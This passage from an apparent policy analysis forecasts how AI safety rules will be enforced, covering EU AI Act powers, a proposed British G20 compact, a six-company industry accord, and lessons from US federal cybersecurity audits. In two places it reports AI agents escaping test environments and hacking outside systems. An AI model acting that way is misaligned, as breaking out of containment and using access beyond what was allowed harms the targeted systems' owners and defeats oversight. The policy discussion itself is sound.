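The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*).

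The EU's rules would score "full" for both legal basis and outside checker, compared with "none" and "part" for the Accord. They would still score "none" for an outcome measure.

The American record is mixed on how much that legal basis helps. CISA missed the statutory deadline for its incident-reporting rule, though the statute has kept the rule from being dropped under a hostile administration. Congress gave nobody the power to punish CISA for being late, whereas the EU has put the duty on companies and given the Commission the power to punish them. That should work better if the Commission uses its power, but nobody can fine the Commission if it doesn't.

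The Commission may use the power soon. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within weeks, after their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers that kind of testing, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Their argument matters beyond these two cases because many worries about advanced models concern what happens before release.

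The Commission will probably open at least one formal case by the end of 2027, but it probably won't have fined a developer under these powers by then, because large companies contest such cases. The EU's main advantage is durability, since repealing or weakening the Act would take a new law agreed by the European Parliament and the member states' governments, and no newly elected leader can cancel it alone.

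Britain is seeking an international agreement instead. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

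So far the Compact has a sponsor and a rough date, but almost none of the other items in the table. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block any text. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), American officials at a February summit in India spoke of rejecting global governance of AI. The G20's existing text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), from September, is also an unpromising foundation because it opens with industry, productivity and jobs.

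Britain will probably get a statement on human control of AI into at least one G20 document in 2027, because governments give up little by endorsing the principle. The document is unlikely to give any outside body the right to inspect a company's models. In terms of the four senses of "carried out", the Compact could be complete by the end of 2027 but have almost no adoption.

### Does the cyber record apply to AI companies?

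Most of the evidence behind these forecasts concerns federal agencies and their computers, and there are four good reasons to doubt that it applies to AI companies.

**There are only a few firms.** The logging rules failed across 23 agencies with thousands of systems. The Accord covers six companies, each with a chief executive who can order a change within a week. The completion forecasts are optimistic for this reason, since the companies resemble the single offices that did well under the 2021 order more than the departments that did badly afterwards. But losing one of six leading developers would do more harm than losing one of 23 agencies, because the developer that drops out may be the one with the most dangerous model, which nobody would then audit. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed.

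**AI changes faster.** A plan written in 2023 still described federal cybersecurity fairly well in 2025. An audit of an AI company's controls could be out of date by the time the auditor finishes, because the company has replaced the model. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards but set no schedule. Speed should have little effect on whether a company hires an auditor by a date three weeks away. It makes the adoption forecasts less reliable and the 2029 and 2030 forecasts much less reliable, since the companies and the technology may be unrecognisable by then. Anyone who thinks AI will transform the economy before 2029 has reason to put little trust in the durability rows.

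**Companies have stronger commercial motives than agencies.** Agencies mostly fell behind because they lacked staff, money or technical means. An AI company usually has the means but may choose not to use them, because it could lose customers by delaying a release. Basu noted a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The cyber audits contain no clear case of an agency that could easily comply and refused, so they can't show how often companies would refuse.

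This is the most serious of the four objections, but companies also have commercial reasons to accept audits. A company that wants to sell to banks or raise money from cautious investors may welcome a respectable auditor. Companies will probably carry out the visible, inexpensive parts of the Accord and resist whatever would slow a release. The forecasts are therefore "likely" both for hiring auditors and for keeping the results private. Companies' resistance to the incident-reporting rule is another reason for concern.

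**The access framework is secret.** Advocacy groups asked the president to publish it in a letter dated 9 September (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). If outsiders can't see what companies and agencies agreed to do, they can't tell whether anyone did it.

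Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the NSA's tests of hacking ability would help developers train their models to pass them, and companies have trade secrets to protect. But the government could keep the tests classified and still publish who runs the reviews, how long they last and how many models have gone through them.

The two fields are most alike in their secrecy, since the White House never published its 2019 cyber plan either. The forecast about early access therefore depends on whether a company releases a top model without a review, which the public can see, though perhaps only if the company or an official talks about it.
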